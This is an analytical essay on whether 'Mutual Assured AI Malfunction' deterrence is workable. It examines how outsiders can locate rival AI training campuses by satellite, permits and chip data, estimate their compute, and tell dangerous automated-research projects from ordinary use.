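# Data-center visibility as the premise of AI sabotage deterrence

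## The deterrence argument and what it assumes about data centers

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states competing to build advanced artificial intelligence. Under the proposal, a state that seeks a decisive lead can expect its rivals to sabotage its project before it is complete. The term comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that far outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking.

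The proposal relies on the fact that AI companies now build their most capable systems in a fairly small number of very large data centers. A rival can threaten to sabotage that work only if it can find the data centers, work out what goes on inside them and seriously damage them.

### Training runs and training campuses

A modern AI model is a network of billions of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights as the network processes an enormous body of text and other data. A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable models of its time, and it uses many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). By December 2025, a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could have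 done 23 runs of that size every month. Developers use the extra capacity for larger models and for experiments before the final run. Training produces a file of weights, and once someone has stored a copy elsewhere, attacking the data center cannot undo the training.

A training campus is a group of data-center buildings at one location, large enough to host frontier training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other (usually less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run AI chips. The largest it knew of in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, whose computing equipment drew 1,246 megawatts, roughly what a mid-sized city uses. Epoch AI assumes in its *Methodology* that capital costs are $38 billion per gigawatt, which puts a site of that size at about $47 billion. Builders have taken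 the largest campuses from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. Operators can switch a campus from training a model one month to answering customers' questions the next without changing the buildings.

### Deterrence, prevention and the nuclear precedent

Deterrence means discouraging an act by attaching a cost to it. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a state arms a threatened ally so that an invasion would go badly. Deterrence by punishment threatens costs that outweigh the gains even if the act succeeds, such as economic sanctions against an invader. Both examples come from *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI. Both kinds need a red line, the action by the rival that triggers the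 response. Drawing on the general literature on deterrence, Abecassis adds that credible denial tends to be more stable and less prone to escalation than punishment. However, denial that only delays the act may not deter anyone.

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, and the United States struck Iran in June 2025 to disrupt its ability to make nuclear weapons. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, compares MAIM to the American effort against Iran but calls it "preemption." Strategists usually reserve that word for a strike against an imminent attack. A half-trained model looks more like a half-built reactor, so "preventive" fits better, although Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that states will see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as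 an imminent threat to their existence.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes first because the other could still retaliate devastatingly. It depends on a secure second strike, meaning forces that would survive a first strike and could then retaliate. MAD is deterrence by punishment, since retaliation does not stop missiles already launched. MAIM takes its name and the idea of mutual vulnerability from MAD, but its threat is mainly one of denial, which a state would carry out before the feared weapon exists.

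### What *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes

Hendrycks and colleagues begin with the motive for sabotage. If one state gets far ahead in AI and keeps control of it, that state may be able to dominate all the others. If it loses control, the AI may destroy both the state and its rivals. A competing government has reason to fear both outcomes and little reason to wait and see which one occurs. Hendrycks and Khoja explain the military threat. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop and field new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. They doubt that American promises of peaceful use would reassure Russia, for example.

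That reasoning depends on the size of the gap between states. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the gap will be large. They put China about six months behind the United States and note that a laggard could steal a finished model's weights. In response, MAIM's proponents point to an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. If research starts to move at machine speed, a lead of a few months could become a very large difference in capability, so a recursion is their main example of a red line.

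They envisage a ladder of escalation that runs from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally broader hostilities that threaten things unconnected with AI. They call any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack, whether it is quiet tampering or a missile strike. MIRI's essay explains that a ladder gives the other side a chance to back down and lets an attacker who is unsure whether milder measures will work try them first. The last step is punishment rather than denial, because it threatens a rival's other assets instead of damaging its AI project. Abecassis expects that states would have to go that far, because he thinks sabotaging the project alone would only slow it.

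*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM is already the default and needs no formal agreement. It argues that because outsiders can spy on AI projects and sabotage them with relative ease, a state that seeks an AI monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion." Abecassis asks why, then, we do not already see threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that nobody had yet come close enough to the red line. That answer is consistent with their claim, but it also means that the absence of such threats and sabotage in 2025 is not evidence for it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments still regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data center as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to prepare such options,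 since that is their job, and that norms follow strategic realities, noting that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

### The argument in six premises

Laid out step by step, the case for MAIM needs all of the following to hold:

1. States fear a rival's lead in AI enough to act against it.
2. They can locate the decisive sites.
3. They can tell a dangerous project from ordinary use.
4. They can reach the project and disable it.
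5. The rival cannot escape premises 2 to 4 in time by dispersing, hardening or hiding its chips.
6. Knowing all this, the rival holds back.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue at length for the fear described above, but their remarks on location are brief and confident. When they consider an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, set in the desert like the original, they say rivals would find it "easily observed by satellite." Elsewhere they describe undeclared data centers as "easily detected via satellite imagery." Both remarks concern where a site is, so they don't help a government that has found forty large data centers and wants to know which of them, if any, is about to start a recursion.

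States need more than satellite images to separate destabilizing AI projects from acceptable uses. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that they rely first on espionage and then on inspections, which the threat of sabotage is supposed to secure. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat must work before a state can detect the violations it is threatening to punish. Spies may partly solve this problem by providing a first view of a project before any inspector arrives. But the proposal then depends heavily on secret intelligence at the stage where satellites are no longer useful.

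The claim that states can reach and disable a project appears throughout the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja give the fullest list of reasons for it. They argue that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most labs have lax security, and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years.

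They also concede, in effect, that an owner could eventually defend against all this, but they argue that doing so would take a long time and make the project much less competitive, just as Hendrycks and colleagues think that burying a data center would be slow and very expensive. The words "in time" in premise 5 therefore matter a good deal. Whether the premise holds depends on how fast a state can make its computing harder to find or hit, compared with how fast AI approaches the red line, so it could be true in one year and false a few years later.

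A rival might race even if its sites stay exposed. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organization, point out that a state loses its program whether it gives the program up or has it sabotaged. If it would lose nothing else, it has little reason not to try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a determined racer would at least have to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research, and that its refusal to negotiate would confirm its intentions to everyone else. They add that a state tempted by an especially risky method might choose a milder one if the threat of sabotage is tied to the risky method. These are reasons to expect slower and more cautious racing. For states to refrain from racing altogether, the argument seems to also need some threat of punishment, or a leadership that hates wasting a huge investment.

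Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* instead divides the argument into three premises, with the United States as the leader in developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) and China as the state that threatens it. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States reaches ASI alone, a 60% chance that China will then take actions that set American AI back by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give roughly a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development as claimed. In this version, facts about data centers appear only among the reasons for and against each premise. For example, centralized chips make American restraint more likely, while underground sites and training spread over many locations make it less likely. A change in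 how companies lay out their computing could therefore change Delaney's estimates a lot, though this dependence is easier to see in the six-premise version.

### Location, purpose and progress

"Visibility" covers three separate things that an outsider may know about a site: its location, its purpose and the project's progress. The purpose might be frontier training, automated research or ordinary service to customers.

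An observer can identify a data center without knowing who uses it. Analysts at Epoch AI use satellite images to date the clearing of land and the arrival of cooling equipment at a campus, but even after a thorough analysis they sometimes don't know which AI company uses it, or how much of it, because rental contracts are often secret. A government with spies can presumably learn more, but it would be relying on different evidence, which could fail for different reasons.

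Deterrence requires a state to know where a rival's data centers are, what they are used for, and how far the work has progressed. A state can't aim an attack without knowing the location, and if it doesn't know the purpose, it may hit a data center that runs hospital software and leave the dangerous one alone. It needs to know the progress to time the attack, because an attack launched years early looks like plain aggression against a commercial industry, and one launched after the decisive system exists is too late. The length of the window depends on how fast a recursion would go. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the path from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to respond. Abecassis thinks events could plausibly move too quickly for anyone outside to notice and react.

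### A description and a recommendation

MAIM refers to two different claims. The descriptive claim is that AI projects are exposed to rivals and that this will hold back any bid for dominance. The normative claim is that states should keep them exposed, because a world of mutually vulnerable projects is safer than the alternatives. Wildeford and Delaney complain that *Superintelligence Strategy* blurs the two. Someone close to the paper, commenting on their article, accepts that it could have been clearer and separates the claims explicitly. The commenter holds that states are fully able to watch and cripple any project that needs a vast concentration of chips, and that they should work to preserve this vulnerability as the facts change, for instance if training comes to need less centralized computing or if governments put their projects under military secrecy. States might agree to keep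 their chips concentrated, disclose where the chips are and what they are doing, and refrain from hardening the sites. A state could impose some of this on its own by threatening to attack a large underground data center while it is still under construction.

The same commenter grants that limited visibility and unreliable attacks make MAIM less stable than MAD. The commenter did not see these as problems when the comment appeared, a period of "terrible security and few frontier datacenters", but thought states would eventually have to deal with them. This is a substantial concession about premise 5. Supporters recommend a policy of preserving exposure because they expect that states will otherwise become able to escape it.

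A government might also accept one claim but not the other, believing that its data centers are exposed today and deciding to fix that as fast as possible. From the same factual premises, Delaney derives different policies for people who want MAIM to work and people who would rather see the United States race. The first group should favor remote sites, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and stop short of the very highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can still see in. The second group should harden data centers early, invest in distributed training and promise severe retaliation for any attack.

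### Two related proposals

Two other proposals rely on the same premises about data centers. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for *Time*, called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with tracking of every GPU sold (the kind of chip that does most AI training). If a country outside the agreement built a large GPU cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." His alliance would enforce a ban that also binds its own members, out of fear of human extinction, whereas under MAIM rivals police each other to preserve a balance of power. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, restates the position with force as the last resort behind a monitored treaty. The second proposal, *AI Governance to Avoid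 Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, is closer to MAIM. It describes a "Threat of Sabotage" regime in which states keep AI progress slow by threatening to interfere with each other's projects, with or without an agreement. Barnett and Scher rate the regime's risk of war as high and prefer an internationally coordinated halt. In their analysis, its stability depends on how well states can see and sabotage each other's projects, and on the breakout time, meaning how long a state would need to advance secretly past the permitted level of capability. They think visibility and the potential for sabotage are both probably high as long as frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. They also note that security at the leading projects has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough to let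 rival governments look inside.

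## Locating a training site from outside

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and a training campus uses so much that its cooling equipment extends outside the buildings. From above, this equipment looks like rows of rectangular units with fans on top, on the roofs or along the walls. Epoch AI searches satellite images for it together with backup diesel generators and an electrical substation, because the combination distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. An American substation usually looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables. Chinese builders often enclose theirs in a building, but the cables still come out of it.

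Construction reveals a site earlier. Sentinel-2 satellite images, which are free and frequent but coarse, show when builders clear the land and add roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less. Epoch AI's analysts can find a site with very little initial information. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of a Meta campus in New Albany, Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance.

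Images can also mislead. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into less space. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an absurd figure for a building of that size. A finished building may also be empty, so Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to check whether a site is running. A foreign government could hardly fly drones over a rival's campus.

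### Permits, announcements and chip purchases

In the United States, public files contain much of what images miss. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, and many local governments post the applications online. A permit gives at least the number and size of the generators. Often it also includes blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned, which no satellite can show before work starts. Generator capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than they would need to run at full load. Plans can also change without the permits showing it, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

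A campus can run without the public grid, at least for a while. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the largest proposals are for AI campuses of several gigawatts that would build and run their own power supply. Such a campus has no grid connection to reveal it, but gas turbines are visible from orbit and need their own air permit. Epoch AI expects almost every site to connect to the grid eventually.

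Companies disclose a surprising amount about their own sites. The developer Crusoe published the power capacity and number of chips at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, in a corporate impact report, and Elon Musk has posted repeatedly about the two Colossus sites. Uptime Intelligence counts more than 350 publicly announced campuses of over 100 megawatts (MW) since early 2021. A company that needs investors, customers and a grid connection has good reason to advertise, but it may also be tempted to exaggerate.

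Chip purchases are a weaker guide to location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page describes a database that uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate how many AI chips each country has. Such data can show that a country has bought more chips than its known sites could hold, but not where the extra chips are. Sales data can also help estimate which chips a known site holds. If a Microsoft site opened in the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI assumes it holds the Nvidia chips Microsoft was buying a few months earlier.

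### How Epoch AI turns pictures into megawatts

Epoch AI measures a site by its IT power, the electricity that the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling. If it knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of server and network power. Usually it doesn't know, and works from the cooling equipment instead. Its analysts fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and use it to estimate how much heat a unit can remove based on the number and width of its fans. To get the IT power, they multiply this estimate by the number of units and divide by a factor that allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

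Epoch AI estimated the cooling capacity of a Google building in Omaha from its seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. The estimate was 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. This was one of only two cases in which Epoch could check such an estimate against the true capacity. Across its whole database, it thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. At Abilene, six sources put each building's total power between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Errors of this size hardly matter to a government that only wants to know where the big sites are, but they matter much more to one trying to work out how large a model its rival could train.

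Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In September, Epoch AI had put the figure at 44%, across 86 sites. These figures are not detection rates, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and those that will stay below about 100 MW, and it has concentrated on the United States. It concedes that it will miss some obscure sites and that the many smaller ones could add up to a lot of capacity. An intelligence agency has more money, better satellites, and spies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a second model based on satellite images, which the firm SemiAnalysis sells to companies, so even private buyers have more to go on than the public record.

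In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first among operating sites, with about 946 MW of IT power. By November 6, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) listed the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first at 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 and then Abilene at 824 MW. Later that month, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2, returning it to first place. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. Anyone can follow the construction of Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

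### What outsiders know about Chinese sites

Outsiders have described Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia in more detail than any other Chinese site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to measure it for Epoch AI. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern buildings have so few cooling towers that they probably contain no powerful AI chips, which leaves four buildings with dense cooling and a combined capacity of about 286 MW.

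Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists the evidence by date, including colored ghosts around cooling fans (which appear in satellite images when the blades are turning), water vapor above a tower in March 2026, and cars outside another building in May. Land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was operating by June 2025, so a rival watching the site would have had twenty months' notice.

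The contents of the buildings are much less certain. Cottier and Bye infer the chips from Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month lag between sale and use. They estimate 81,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip from 2022, that would match the site's speed), with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* log shows that a revision in November cut the estimate from 89,000 and the power from 184 to 170 MW. At Abilene, the analysts could compare a developer's own chip count with several estimates of power. At Horinger, they had images, some Huawei documentation, a reported figure for how full the racks were, and a local government notice that one building had completed its acceptance filing.

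None of this suggests that China treats its large data centers as secrets. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) carries a drone photograph of a data center in the city of Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and gives the region's total computing capacity as 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. (A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second.) Such totals are hard to use without knowing the precision of the arithmetic. If this one refers to 8-bit arithmetic, the whole region has the equivalent of about 183,000 H100s, and Horinger alone accounts for 44% of them. If it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 equivalent doubles and Horinger's share falls to 22%.

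Announced capacity can also differ from what has been built. In August 2026 the energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported. The company said that no other single AI data center in the world could produce more output. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs, examined several top contenders closely, and found only two, neither of them Envision's, likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The most likely explanation is that most of the 2 gigawatts did not exist yet, but an outsider would need recent images to be sure. News of plans also leaks out before there is much to photograph. Unnamed people told reporters that the AI company DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site it is building in the region, according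 to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

The two countries therefore differ less in whether outsiders can find their big campuses than in how much outsiders can then learn about them. A Chinese analyst can read American permits, tax agreements and stock market filings from Beijing, while an American analyst has to estimate from images and scraps of official news. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without rules that make suppliers identify their customers, and expresses hope that Washington secretly maintains a credible estimate. All of this concerns sites whose owners were not trying to hide them. A search that starts from news reports and known hubs would be a poor test of whether outsiders could find a deliberately hidden site.

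### How large a site does one run need?

So far, the premise that rivals can locate the decisive sites looks fairly safe, at least if those sites are campuses. It is less safe if what matters is a single training run, as some arithmetic shows.

Developers measure a run by the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. In practice it spends part of its time waiting for data, so suppose it achieves 40% of that speed. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, and one chip therefore delivers

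10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

A run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 such chips. At 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip, which allows for the rest of the server and the network, the run draws about 45 MW, or 5% of Colossus 2 at its September size.

Newer Nvidia chips need less power for the same computing capacity. Cottier and Bye rate the B200 and B300 at about 2.5 H100s. A B200 can draw up to 1.2 kW alone, or about 2.1 kW with Epoch AI's usual allowance for everything around the chip. Cottier and Bye put Colossus 2 at about 14 times Horinger's capacity, or some 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and dividing its 946 MW by that number also gives about 2.1 kW for every 2.5 H100s. They rate Huawei's Ascend 910C at 0.76 of an H100, and Horinger's power and chip numbers imply about 1.5 kW per chip.

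| Chip | Size of run (operations) | Chips for 90 days | Power | Share of Colossus 2 (946 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | 5% |
| Nvidia B200 | 10^26 | 13,000 | 27 MW | 3% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 10^26 | 42,000 | 63 MW | 7% |
| Nvidia H100 | 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 MW | 48% |
| Nvidia B200 | 10^27 | 130,000 | 270 MW | 29% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 10^27 | 420,000 | 630 MW | 67% |

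These numbers are rough, and some of the assumptions probably make them too high. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which would roughly halve the number of chips and the power needed. Training for six months instead of three would also roughly halve both, while poor utilization would increase them.

With any of the three chips, a run of 10^26 operations fits into a site below the 100 MW at which Epoch AI usually starts keeping records. A run of 10^27 exceeds that threshold and needs a campus that would be conspicuous from orbit, unless the developer uses 8-bit arithmetic and takes longer. American export controls also push Chinese developers toward less efficient chips. The same run takes more than twice as much power on Huawei hardware as on Nvidia's current chips, and needs correspondingly more cooling. The chips already operating at Horinger could complete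 a run of 10^26 in about five weeks, but 10^27 would take them about a year.

### Anthropic's figures

AI companies usually don't disclose which of these sizes is realistic, for competitive reasons, but Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed part of the answer on December 4, 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

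Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations can miss capable models and that the company has since June recommended lowering it to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. On the assumptions above, a run at the lower threshold needs about 3,200 H100s and 4.5 MW.

Outsiders had overestimated training compute partly because they knew roughly how much computing power a company had and assumed that it spent a typical share on its best model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who used Anthropic's overall supply to speculate that its Mythos model took about 10^27 operations. That guess may still be right, because Kaplan's statement covers only most models. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes similar estimates on the forum LessWrong,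 makes the same point about Mythos and its sibling Fable in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. He had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 50,000 H100s' worth of training, and he cut that to about 25,000 after the disclosure.

The forum user backslashN called the news "really bad" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, and noted McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Nesov is less alarmed, since the effect on such agreements depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities turn out to need. He also guesses that Anthropic's next very large model will take around 1.5 × 10^27 operations to train. The company has postponed that training to January 2027. On B200s it would draw about 400 MW for three months, which would again require a campus.

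Still, the disclosure weakens the link between seeing a campus and seeing a training run. Satellites can easily find Colossus 2, but they cannot single out the 3% of it that might be training an important model, and the same work could be happening in one of many ordinary data centers that nobody has thought worth photographing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Others own or use the rest, and much of it is in buildings big enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

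### The computing that surrounds the final run

Companies build sites far larger than one such run needs. At the same 40% utilization, Colossus 2 at its September size could complete a run of 10^26 operations in less than three days. But the companies also need computing power for the experiments that precede a final run, most of which lead nowhere, for generating and grading training data with existing models, and for answering customers with finished ones.

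*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. The research share includes both final training runs and experiments, but the cost of a final run can be roughly estimated. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Half of the $8.9 billion would pay for about thirty such runs, and a single run of 10^27 operations would use less than a third of that half.

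The best reply to anyone who concludes from Kaplan's figures that location no longer matters is that a project also needs computing for experiments. If it had only enough computing for its final run, it would have to know in advance exactly what to run. Kaplan himself still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in computing for experiments accounts for a large part of Anthropic's recent speed. He uses a model, borrowed from Greenblatt, in which progress in AI software is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Neither labor nor computing is much use without the other, because researchers' ideas have to be tested.

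The same formula also shows the limits of the reply. A project with a leading company's researchers but a tenth of its research computing would improve its software at about 35% of the leader's speed (0.1 to the power 0.45). That is a serious handicap, but the project would still make progress. Experiments are also many separate jobs, which do not all have to run at one site. If the leader publishes its methods or fails to protect them, a follower can skip many of these experiments, and the final training run may be most of the work it has to do.

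MAIM is aimed mainly at a leader, particularly one that tries to automate its research. If Tadepalli is right, large numbers of automated researchers would be of little use without a lot of computing for experiments, so such a leader would probably still need large campuses that rivals can find. A follower that repeats a known method with 27 MW of current chips would be much harder to locate.

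## Telling a dangerous project from ordinary computing

A government that has found all of a rival's large campuses still has to learn what the chips inside them are doing. This is hard to tell from the buildings, because the same servers, with different software, can train a model, run a finished one to answer requests (inference) or carry out automated research. Automated research involves both training and inference. Copies of a model use inference to read earlier results, write code and propose experiments, and other chips then run the experiments, many of which are small training runs.

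An intelligence recursion would look much like ordinary work at a busy AI company, because a thousand copies of a model designing their successor would load the chips in much the same way as a thousand copies repairing customers' software.

An outsider could probably tell that a data center is busy, but not whether the result will be a better chatbot or an automated scientist. Spinning fans show that a building is running. A continuous record of its electricity use might help distinguish training, which goes on all night, from serving customers, most of whom work by day. The record would help less if the company serves several continents, because demand continues around the clock and research can fill any idle hours. Recent training methods make the two even harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of the run generating answers for a grader to score, which is inference, the same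 kind of computing used to serve customers.

Progress is harder still to observe. The best evidence is test scores for unreleased models, research notes, and logs of what AI agents have done. These are all files inside a company, so a rival has to steal them, find someone who will talk, or rely on what the company chooses to publish.

### Arnold's four problems

Jason Ross Arnold examines what this means for MAIM in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold finds the framework compelling but doubts that the United States and China can observe each other well enough for it to work. He argues that the proxies for AI progress are weak, development is fast, there are many developers to monitor, and espionage can itself provoke the other side.

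States would mainly watch computing power, chips and data centers. Arnold objects that progress may come instead from new algorithms, new architectures, or ways of learning more from less data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which DeepSeek built with much less money and infrastructure than American frontier models required. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading AI developers said they were surprised. R1 is somewhat weaker evidence than Arnold suggests, because it brought DeepSeek close to the American leaders but not ahead of them, and everyone learned about it because DeepSeek published it. Kaplan's statement that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities is stronger evidence for Arnold's objection.

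Arnold fears that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and deploy it, or lose control of it, before rivals clearly understood what was happening. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a "fast takeoff" to superintelligence that would last minutes, hours or days. A government that suspects this is happening can wait for better information or attack based on what it knows. Arnold thinks the fear of permanent domination would push it toward attacking.

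The number of developers stretches intelligence services further. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, and several more in allied countries. He thinks China has the easier task, because security at Western laboratories is lax, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic counterintelligence. Chinese firms often publish their models, which gives Americans some insight into what those firms could do some months earlier, but MAIM depends on knowing what they are about to do.

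Arnold's last problem is that an agent who copies research files to judge a rival's progress also steals the research, and the victim cannot easily tell which was the purpose. Each side will therefore guard its projects closely, and may spread false information to seem further behind than it is. The superpowers tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, but Arnold notes that even then botched missions almost led to dangerous escalation. This is probably the most serious of his four problems, because satellites cannot replace spies here.

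Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but they say the race for superintelligence would bring both dangers with or without MAIM. That is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a recommendation, since states that will spy and threaten anyway may do so more safely if they have discussed their red lines. It does not support MAIM as a description of the world, because a threat is a weak deterrent when the state making it cannot tell what to target or when to act, whatever the reason for the poor visibility.

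### False alarms and missed projects

Arnold gives an example of a false positive and a false negative. In the first, American analysts see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington then activates its sabotage plans. In the second, American agencies miss a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence without opposition. Arnold doesn't quantify either error, but a short calculation shows that in a search for something rare, false positives can far outnumber correct detections.

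Suppose that a rival has 500 large sites and that 2 of them host a dangerous project. An indicator catches 90% of the dangerous sites and wrongly flags 5% of the other 498. The expected number of flagged sites is

2 × 0.9 + 498 × 0.05 = 1.8 + 24.9 = 26.7.

The analysts have about 27 flagged sites, and fewer than 2 of them are dangerous. The chance that any given flagged site is dangerous is 1.8 / 26.7, or about 7%. The indicator is good by most standards, but there are 249 harmless sites for every dangerous one, so a small error rate among the harmless sites produces most of the alarms. In a year when the rival has no dangerous project, the indicator still flags 25 sites.

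These numbers are invented, and better intelligence would change them. The table shows two ways to improve the odds.

| Search | Sites flagged | Really dangerous | Chance that a flagged site is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 sites, one indicator | 26.7 | 1.8 | 7% |
| 500 sites, two independent indicators that must agree | 2.9 | 1.6 | 57% |
| Only the 50 largest sites, one indicator | 4.2 | 1.8 | 43% |

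Requiring a second indicator of the same quality to flag a site as well helps a great deal, but only if the two fail for unrelated reasons, and a rival's deception could make both fail at once. It also raises the chance of missing at least one of the two real projects from 19% to 34%. Searching only the largest sites helps if the dangerous projects are certain to be among them, which is plausible for a leader that automates its research but much less so for a follower that needs a single modest run.

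Analysts could also start with companies instead of buildings. If one of twelve developers has a dangerous project, a developer flagged by the same indicator has a 62% chance of being the culprit (an expected 0.9 real alarms against 0.55 false ones). A well-placed spy in a company is therefore more useful than a clever way of reading power use. Analysts would still have to find out which buildings the project occupies, and rental contracts often conceal this.

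How much the false alarms matter depends on how a state uses the list. Narrowing 500 sites to 27 suspects is an excellent result for an intelligence agency deciding where to look more closely. Attacking all 27 would be a disaster, because about 25 of the attacks would hit sites running hospital records, banks and chatbots, and fewer than two would hit a dangerous project. A state can accept more uncertainty on the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder than on the higher ones, although even covert sabotage of a harmless site might start the kind of crisis the strategy is meant to prevent.

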